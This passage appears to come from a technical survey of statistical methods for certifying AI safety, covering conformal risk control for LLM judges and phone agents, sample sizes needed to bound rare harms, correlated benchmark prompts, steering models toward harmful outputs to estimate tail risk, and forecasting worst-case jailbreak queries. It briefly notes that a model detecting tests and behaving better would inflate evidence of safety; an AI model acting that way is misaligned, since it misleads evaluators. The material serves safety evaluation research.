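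Learn then Test's stronger guarantee allows fewer failures. With 500 pass-or-fail cases and a 5 per cent limit on the failure rate, conformal risk control accepts a threshold with up to 24 failures. Learn then Test at 95 per cent confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) accepts up to 16 if the evaluator tests thresholds in order, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first one that fails certification. If the evaluator instead divides $\delta$ equally among 50 thresholds, the maximum falls to 10.

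### Language models and agents

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied high-probability calibration to language models that judge which of two summaries is better. The target was agreement with most human annotators in at least 90 per cent of the cases the system decided. A cheap model judged first and passed a case to a stronger one when it was unsure. If the strongest model was also unsure, the system abstained. With 500 calibration cases and $\delta=0.1$, the system decided 55.7 per cent of cases and met the target in 90.8 per cent of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold chosen because its observed error was below 10 per cent, decided 57.7 per cent of cases but met the target in only 47.5 per cent of runs. This is good evidence that the statistical correction matters even when it hardly changes the number of abstentions.

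Correcting for several thresholds can also weaken the stated guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), which studies models that describe images, tests each threshold at a risk of 10 per cent but guarantees a level of 17 per cent for all of them at once.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to score the risk of each tap or keystroke a phone assistant proposes. Conformal risk control sets the score above which the system intervenes, for example by asking the user to confirm. The risk limit was 5 per cent, with 1,075 calibration cases. On 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, 4.37 per cent of actions were harmful. The rate of needless interventions was 19.2 per cent on those tasks and 0.4 per cent on 150 benign tasks.

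However, the 5 per cent limit was easy to meet. Three of the four agents that Feng and colleagues ran without a guard had harm rates below it on the same harmful tasks (0.40, 0.84 and 3.58 per cent). The guard's benefit was that it led to the right outcome, which for some tasks was a refusal, in 79.8 per cent of cases, compared with 37.5 to 54.5 per cent for the unguarded agents.

The loss also counts harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposed, including those the guard blocked. If the guard let through a fifth of the proposals, a 5 per cent limit would allow a quarter of the executed actions to be harmful. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) avoids this problem in question answering by bounding the error rate among the answers the model gives, as Jung and colleagues do for judges. A limit on each action can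 also be weak for a whole task. With an independent 5 per cent chance of harm at each step, a 20-step task would cause harm at least once 64 per cent of the time.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the failure rate of whole tasks. A simulated robot arm hands over to an expert whenever a learned estimate of its error exceeds a threshold set by the Learn then Test procedure. Average task success rose by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points, and the system met its target in most settings. Calibration takes many rollouts because each handover changes what the robot encounters next, so every candidate threshold has to be tested separately. Testing 20 thresholds on 200 tasks would take 4,000 rollouts.

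| Work | Calibration cases | Failure counted | Limit | Measured | Refused or passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, kitchen | 400 | Wrong plan | 15% | 13% | 67% of scenarios |
| Ren and colleagues, sorting | 400 | Wrong plan at any step | 25% | 24% | 92% of trials |
| Jung and colleagues | 500 | Disagreement with people, among cases decided | 10% | Limit met in 90.8% of runs | 44.3% of cases |
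| Feng and colleagues, harmful tasks | 1,075 | Harmful action executed, among all proposed | 5% | 4.37% | 19.2% needless interventions |

### The price in abstentions

Some abstention is unavoidable when the model's own error rate $\mu$ is above the limit. Even if every refused case would have been an error, refusing a share $a$ leaves an error rate of $(\mu-a)/(1-a)$ among the rest. Setting this to at most $\varepsilon$ gives

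$$a\ge\frac{\mu-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

which is the usual form of a limit that Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves for any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution. GPT-4 on its own agreed with people on about 79 per cent of the summaries, so a 10 per cent limit requires abstaining on at least 12 per cent. Jung and colleagues' system abstained on 44 per cent.

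Most of that gap comes from the confidence score, which ranks some correct answers below wrong ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gives an extreme example. When a 7-billion-parameter model used the average log-probability of its answer's tokens as its confidence, it could answer only 0.9 per cent of a set of science questions while keeping its error rate at 10 per cent. When it checked its own answers instead, it could answer 46.3 per cent. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which offers no formal guarantee, eleven models declined to answer 12.3 per cent of questions on average, but with ordinary prompting they would have got only 31.3 per cent of those wrong.

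For limits of 5 or 10 per cent, letting the system ask a person for help in exchange for a guarantee is often worthwhile. Ren and colleagues spent about an hour and a half labelling the 400 examples for a single-step task, far less than it would take to train a robot that is right 87 per cent of the time unaided. The exchange makes sense where questions are a small burden and mistakes are much worse, but not if the system was meant to work without a person.

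### Rare harms and hidden subgroups

The method can't reach very low failure rates with a few hundred cases. In the risk-control formula, a pass-or-fail loss has $B=1$, so even with no failures in calibration the left-hand side is $1/(n+1)$. With 400 cases, the lowest possible limit is therefore about 0.25 per cent. If the limit is set lower, the threshold becomes infinite and the output trivial, as *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains for prediction intervals. For KnowNo, this would mean keeping every option and always asking for help. A limit of one in a million requires 999,999 calibration cases, and the most overconfident mistake among them would determine how cautious the system had to be. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence in that limit requires about three million cases.

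Averages can also hide failures, as with the robot that works in nine warehouses and never in the tenth. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that 90 per cent coverage can mean that the prediction sets always contain the right answer for nine tenths of people and never for the rest. Learn then Test doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee holds with high probability over the random draw of calibration data, but the risk it bounds is still an average over cases.

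The phone assistant's harm rate depends heavily on the mix of harmful and benign tasks. Feng and colleagues report a combined rate of 2.19 per cent, half the 4.37 per cent rate for harmful tasks alone, because they weight the two kinds of task equally and the benign tasks contain no harmful actions. If only one action in a hundred came from a harmful task, the combined rate would be 0.04 per cent, even though the guard would be no better at stopping harm.

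An evaluator who knows which groups matter can calibrate a separate threshold for each, which takes a few hundred cases per group. But Angelopoulos and Bates note that coverage for each individual input is impossible to guarantee in general.

### When there is no safe fallback

Conformal risk control assumes that the most cautious setting has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ in every case. A classifier can always meet this condition by listing every class, and a robot at a kitchen counter can meet it by stopping and waiting. The condition may not hold for a car in the fast lane, which can't simply stop, or for a medical assistant, which may do harm by declining to answer in an emergency.

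Deferring to a person makes a system safer only to the extent that the person answers correctly. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, points out that a deferral rate alone does not show what happens to the deferred cases. Ren and colleagues assume that people always help correctly. If the kitchen robot's helper answered 5 per cent of questions wrongly, with questions in 67 per cent of scenarios, the failure rate would rise by about 3.4 percentage points. A more cautious threshold would lead to more questions and so more of these errors. The bound would include such errors if the robot and helper were tested together, with whole-task failure as the loss, and the helpers in calibration were no more careful than those in use.

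The fallback can also be an older policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much more probable a new policy can make any action than an old one whose risk is already acceptable, much as SPoRt does. The method chooses the limit by reweighting the old policy's data, and if no limit passes, the old policy stays in use. The guarantee again holds on average, and it includes an extra term that grows if replacing one calibration case would move the limit a lot. In practice, the method can only approximate the weights the guarantee requires. In a task modelled on designing biological molecules, the new policy without this control came to propose unusable sequences more than 80 per cent of the time. The method kept that rate near the chosen level, but the settings that improved the final designs allowed more than 60 per cent of proposals to be unusable,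 which is tolerable when a failure wastes a laboratory test but not when it injures someone.

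## How many failure-free trials rare harms require

Showing that a system fails at most once in a million uses takes about three million failure-free trials at 95 per cent confidence. A popular language model could still fail often at that rate. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, and OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At a billion queries a day, one failure in a million is 1,000 failures a day. A test with no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts only bounds the failure rate at 0.57 per cent, which would allow 5.7 million failures a day at the same volume.

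A thousand rude answers a day may be tolerable, but giving out usable instructions for a weapon that often is not. The acceptable rate for the worst harms may therefore be far below one in a million.

### The argument from aircraft software

Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that meeting this requirement still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Demonstrating by testing that it has been met takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

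*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet aircraft standards once they had removed 23. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and waiting for the 23rd alone to appear would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs examined, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

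A Bayesian analysis doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini start from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance of the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, must already almost believe that before testing starts.

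A developer's track record can't justify such a strong belief. If we start out similarly ignorant and all $n$ of the developer's earlier products succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, that leaves an 8 per cent chance of failure, even if the new product really is like the old ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long failure-free run can make us confident that it hasn't. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour in many places at once, so the old version's clean record is weak evidence about the new one.

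The bound depends on the number of independent trials, which can be run much faster for language models than for flight computers. A developer can run many copies of a language model in parallel, whereas a flight computer has to be tested more or less in real time. At the mid-2025 rate, ChatGPT's users sent three million messages in under two minutes. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day, but can be tested at ten a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing, compared with more than a million years for a flight computer.

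In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and denied having proposed any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They saw the main doubt about such tests as whether the test set-up and the procedure for marking outputs right or wrong can be trusted. The same doubt applies to language models. Suppose an automatic judge flags none of three million answers. If it misses half of all harmful answers, the bound on the harm rate is one in 500,000 instead of one in a million. If it always misses one kind of harm, the test gives no bound on that kind.

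### Why redundancy doesn't rescue the argument

Another response is to require less reliability from each component and use several. British nuclear guidelines, for example, limited the reliability claimed for safety-critical software to one failure in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free trials can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the required reliability.

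Identical copies of a program are no use for this purpose because they contain the same bugs. Engineers instead have separate teams write different versions, which then vote on each output. With three versions that each fail on a share $p$ of inputs, the majority is wrong whenever at least two fail together. If they fail independently, the probability of this is

$$3p^2-2p^3\approx 3p^2.$$

In Butler and Finelli's example, $p$ is one in a million and the program runs once a second. A single version would fail in about one hour out of 280. If the versions fail independently, the voting system would fail in about one hour out of 93 million. Without independence, they could say only that the system's failure probability is between zero and about 1 per cent per hour.

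Experiments have found that program versions written by separate teams do not fail independently. In one, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Independence predicts that a given pair will fail together on one input in a million, but the pair will actually fail together on one in 10,000.

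Testing also cannot establish whether the remaining dependence is small enough. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no simultaneous failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

A language model with a separate filter raises the same problem. If each lets through one harmful request in 1,000, the pair lets through one in a million only if the requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter. Cleverly disguised requests may well get past both.

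Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI agents make a similar assumption when they divide a long task into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and runs it a few times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. At 97.5 per cent confidence, these 40 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 8.8 per cent at every milestone. Multiplying the four rates gives at most one chance in 16,600 of passing all four in a row. Establishing the same limit directly would take about 61,000 runs of the whole task without a success.

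However, an agent in use can try many times, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts an agent can make while its probability of completing the task stays at or below 1 per cent, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 runs support that limit for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10.

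Both figures hold only if the agent's chance of success at each milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. A hidden common cause would break this condition. For example, if one unusual prompt made the agent succeed at all four milestones, multiplying the chances would no longer be valid, and the limit for a single pass would rise from 0.006 to 8.8 per cent.

### What a clean benchmark is worth

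Kaur approaches the problem from the evaluator's side and asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. The analysis compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an unacceptable harm rate $p_u$. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate $p_s=rp_u$, where $r$ is usually a half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on $n$ independent prompts is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

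$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. A ratio near 1 means the test provides almost no evidence. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who began with even odds would lower the probability of the 0.1 per cent rate from 50 to 44 per cent.

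To bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold $\tau$, which Kaur derives from the costs of the two possible mistakes, the evaluator needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)]}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

Kaur calls the most that any one result can achieve within a fixed budget its evidential ceiling. With at most $N_{\max}$ prompts, a clean result can reach the threshold only if the harm rate in question is above

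$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 prompts, $r=0.5$ and $\tau=0.5$, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. If a harm is rarer than that, seeing no failures in all 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds that the model is unacceptable.

Replacing the acceptable model with one that never causes harm ($r=0$) only halves the boundary, so the choice of comparison matters much less than the number of test prompts. Three million independent prompts would move the boundary to about one in two million. Running that many takes little compute compared with a day's traffic, but it is harder to obtain millions of prompts that are really different and to judge the answers reliably.

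The table gives the probability that a model with the stated harm rate passes without a failure. It also gives the number of prompts needed to keep this probability below 5 per cent, and the number of failure-free prompts needed to reduce tenfold the odds that the model has the stated harm rate rather than half that rate. The last row extends Kaur's figures using the same formulas.

| True harm rate | Clean sheet on 520 prompts | On 2,100 | On 100,000 | Prompts for under 5% | Prompts for tenfold shift |
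|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | Under 0.1% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 | 460,514 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99.8% | 90.5% | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 is thus more likely than not to complete AdvBench without a failure. That result still supports the upper bound of 0.57 per cent, but we can't use it to confidently distinguish this model from one that gives harmful answers a tenth as often.

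Kaur audited eight evaluation suites in this way, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to detect a harm rate of 1 per cent, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1 per cent. All eight are too small to compare models reliably at low rates. If one model's harm rate is 1 per cent and another's is 0.5 per cent, the smallest suite has a 15 per cent chance of detecting the difference and the largest has a 59 per cent chance. An 80 per cent chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

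The audit is a calculation from the suites' sizes, since Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all of them. Not all of the suites measure harm. The smallest, XSTest, uses safe prompts to measure how often a model refuses needlessly, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test. A failure-free result on either would be weak evidence of how often a model gives harmful answers.

Kaur also finds that seeing no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than seeing one. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 per cent for the worse model, it is 1.4 times as strong. This comparison is a little misleading, because the worse model would produce about five harmful answers and the better one between two and three, so a single harmful answer also points to the better model. When the worse model's rate is below about 0.13 per cent, one harmful answer is the stronger evidence, and it points to the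 worse model.

### When prompts resemble one another

All these numbers assume independent prompts, whereas prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. In Kaur's example, with $m=25$ and $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is $1+24\times0.1=3.4$, so 520 prompts count as 153. Putting 153 into the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.57 to 1.9 per cent.

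Kaur warns that this last step is only approximate, because the design effect describes variances and not the probability of observing no failures. A beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, is better. For the same family size and correlation, it gives a bound of about 1.2 per cent. This is still twice the figure for independent prompts, but the design-effect correction overstates how much correlation raises the bound here.

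Real correlations can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance questions generated from rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The average correlation within a rule was 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40. The benchmark's roughly 5,000 questions therefore provided only as much statistical information as about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error on a score of 75 per cent grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

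Even a small correlation matters if the families are large. When *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, into 14 subjects of about 859 questions each, the number of questions needed to tell one pair of models apart rose from 432 to 13,621. That increase implies a correlation below 0.04. These two benchmarks measure accuracy, so their correlations may not carry over to harmful answers, but they show that 0.1 is not a pessimistic assumption.

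More paraphrases can't make up for too few families, because the effective number of prompts in a family approaches $1/\rho$ as $m$ grows. With a correlation of 0.1, a family counts for at most ten independent prompts, so by this measure three million effective prompts would take at least 300,000 families. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same limit to repeated ratings by a language-model judge, where ten ratings of the same answer were typically equivalent to between one and two independent ones.

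Readers usually can't make the correction themselves. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers. Only one harm rate was reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none of the documents gave the correlation.

Evaluators may test an agent on a task only once, because each run is expensive. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) repeated its tasks to measure how often agents caused damage. One model caused damage in 4 of 16 runs of a task about approving changes, so a single run would probably have shown no damage. Many other tasks showed no damage in eight runs, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the damage rate on each of them still extends to 36.9 per cent.

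### Where a few hundred trials are enough

Existing benchmarks are large enough for harms that occur in about 1 per cent of cases. If a model has no failures on 138 independent prompts, the odds that its harm rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent fall by half. If it has none on 915, they fall by a factor of 100.

This is useful because a harm that is rare among all queries can be common among the few queries likely to lead to it. Suppose one query in 10,000 asks for help with something dangerous, and the model gives harmful help in 1 per cent of those cases. The rate over all queries is one in a million, but 299 failure-free trials on dangerous requests are enough to exclude a rate that high. The evaluator has to know how common such requests are, test on representative ones and have good reason to ignore harm from ordinary queries.

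For rarer harms, Kaur recommends better tests over bigger ones. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a test procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. A clean result over $n$ independent repetitions then has the likelihood ratio

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, and three failed campaigns reduce them by a factor of more than 700. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to achieve a ninefold reduction in the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.1 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent.

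A failed attack campaign can be weak evidence of safety even when attackers usually succeed. If they succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one does in the first example. The attack success rates that evaluators often publish can't show this because they don't separate the two kinds of model.

Each trial is now a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has carried out one trial. A second trial must use a different operator or random seed and carry over nothing from the first.

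To measure $q_1$, evaluators need a reference model that they know to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Evaluators also need a fair number of runs. If a campaign succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts on the reference model, the 95 per cent lower bound on $q_1$ is only 61 per cent. With $q_1$ at that bound and $q_0$ at 10 per cent, a failed campaign against the new model reduces the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 2.3, compared with nine if $q_1$ were 90 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that $q_1$ is at least 90 per cent takes 29 successes in 29 attempts.

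Evaluators also need an acceptable reference model, or at least an upper limit on $q_0$. The unsafe reference must be about as hard to catch in testing as an unsafe version of the new model would be. If the new model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the measured $q_1$ will be too high and the clean result will look like stronger evidence than it is.

Even with good reference models, the result only compares two hypotheses. Three failed attack campaigns can make it very unlikely that a model resembles the unsafe reference, but they don't show that it gives fewer than one harmful answer in a million. A model could resist expert attackers in all three and still give harmful answers at that rate in ordinary use.

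## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

An evaluator who can't run three million independent trials may still be able to estimate a failure rate of one in a million, but only with information that ordinary sampling doesn't use. Importance sampling uses knowledge of where failures are likely to occur. The evaluator draws most test cases from there and gives each one less weight, because such cases are rare in use.

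### Testing where failures are likely

Suppose case $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in use and $q(x)$ in the test. From $n$ test cases, the evaluator estimates the failure rate as

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,L(x_i),$$

where $L(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. These are the same importance weights that correct logged data, except that here the evaluator chooses $q$. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every case in which the policy can fail.

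If a delivery robot falls on a tenth of icy deliveries, and one delivery in 10,000 is icy, its failure rate from falls on ice is one in 100,000. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 test deliveries, each with an even chance of being icy. Icy deliveries are 5,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each gets a weight of 0.0002. About 50 icy deliveries end in a fall, so the estimated failure rate is $50\times0.0002/1{,}000$, or one in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 14 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.3 million deliveries for the same precision.

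Now suppose that another one in 10,000 deliveries crosses a cattle grid, where the robot gets stuck half the time, and that the evaluator hasn't thought of this. The true failure rate is then six in 100,000. The 500 or so deliveries without ice have only a 2.5 per cent chance of including a failure on a cattle grid. The method is still right on average, but someone who runs it once has a 39 in 40 chance of getting an estimate of about one in 100,000, give or take 14 per cent, which is six times too low. Otherwise, one failure with a weight of 2 will push the estimate to about 0.2 per cent, more than 30 times too high.

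The evaluator could compute a valid upper bound, but it would be 600 times the estimate. After about 500 deliveries without ice and with no failures, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the robot fails in at most 0.6 per cent of such deliveries. Lowering that bound takes more ordinary tests. A lower bound doesn't have this problem, because overlooked failures can only add to the true rate. Importance sampling is therefore better suited to showing that a system fails too often than to showing that it fails rarely enough.

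Some of the largest speedups come from automated driving, where engineers can build a probability model of the surrounding traffic. Shuo Feng, Haowei Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash. They then weighted the outcomes by how probable the manoeuvres were in a model of natural traffic. A real automated car drove on test tracks among these simulated vehicles, and the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic. The resulting crash rate is only as accurate as the traffic model, and reweighting can't account for kinds of crash that the model leaves out.

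### Making a language model misbehave on purpose

A language model can refuse the same harmful request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token, but with random sampling it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent.

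Angell and colleagues estimate such rates from fewer samples by drawing answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model. To make this version, they compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This weight is a product of one ratio per token, so it could be extreme for a long answer, as it is for long rollouts in logged data. To limit this, the altered model can mix in some of the original's probabilities at every token, and sampling can switch to the original model after the first few tokens, after which every ratio is 1.

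The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that failure rate, ordinary sampling with 500 samples would find no failures 95 per cent of the time.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest answers. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 appears once on average in that many samples, but it has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing, and they excluded queries whose samples contained no harmful answers. The check is therefore convincing at one in 1,000 and weak at one in 10,000, and it cannot test the smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. A paraphrase of that request had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000, so the estimate for one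 wording may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable way to judge whether an answer is harmful. It can miss kinds of harmful answers that the original model sometimes gives but the altered model seldom does.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, replace the weights with an extrapolation. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request. If a blend with 60 per cent of the original complies 10 per cent of the time, and one with 80 per cent complies 1 per cent of the time, extrapolating the trend gives 0.1 per cent for the original. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the original's share increases, but they have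 no theory showing that it must.

The 30-fold saving applies to sorting prompts, not to measuring rates. The test used prompts with which the model had never complied in 100 attempts. The score was the probability that a prompt with which it complied at least once in 100,000 attempts ranked above one with which it never did. This score would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too low. Pernice and Aranguri also report beating importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew every answer from the fully altered model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

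### Forecasting the worst query

All these language-model estimates concern queries that the evaluator already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast the worst of the queries that will arrive after release. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A hundred failed jailbreaks may have elicitation probabilities ranging from one in a trillion to one in 1,000. An evaluator who records only passes and failures misses these differences, and the highest probabilities show how close the model is to failing.

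The forecast extrapolates the pattern among the highest elicitation probabilities. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the top 1 per cent have probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the highest is $10^{-4}$. Between the one-in-100 query and the one-in-1,000 query, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7 per cent.

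In general, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. They assume that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

and estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries, $\psi=-(\ln n+b)/a$. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions these follow one of three patterns, and a straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel.

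A long extrapolation from ten points is fragile. If the highest probability in the example had been $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the same calculation would give 0.3 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent for the worst query in 100,000.

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each query would elicit one fixed sentence of instructions from each of two released Claude models and the base models behind them. Using 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent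 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

This is a forecast based on an assumption about the tail, not a bound with guaranteed coverage, and it has no confidence parameter. The 34 per cent figure describes only these experiments and may not hold for another model or set of queries. A sample of 1,000 queries supports only a much weaker guarantee. By the zero-failure formula, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.3 per cent of all queries have a higher elicitation probability than the highest in the sample. Among 90,000 queries, that allows about 270 with higher probabilities, and it doesn't limit how much higher they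 are.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability that at least one of $n$ answers shows the behaviour, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. This aggregate probability can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 99.3 per cent. Forecasts of the aggregate probability from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

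Errors were much smaller, around a factor of 1.5, in an experiment that counted any answer containing a key term for the substance instead of one fixed sentence. But that experiment sampled only 100 to 500 answers per query, so it could detect only probabilities of roughly 0.2 per cent and above, which can increase by a much smaller factor before they reach 1.

Even a rough forecast can help an evaluator decide where to look for failures. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. The choice was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the model that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the choice was right 79 per cent of the time.

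The experiments assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they leave out users who adapt. The worst-query forecasts also cover deployments at most 900 times the size of the evaluation, and the forecasts of at least one harmful answer cover deployments at most 5,000 times its size. A popular model receives a billion queries a day, so forecasting one day's traffic from 1,000 evaluation queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

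### When the forecasts err low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) reports that the straight-line forecast usually errs high, except when the evaluation misses a rare kind of query that causes failures in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, attribute the upward bias to the usual way of plotting the highest scores, which on average treats them as less rare than they are and so makes the forecast rise too fast. The forecast errs low if the scores rise faster than a straight line beyond the sample, or if they jump because a new kind of query appears.

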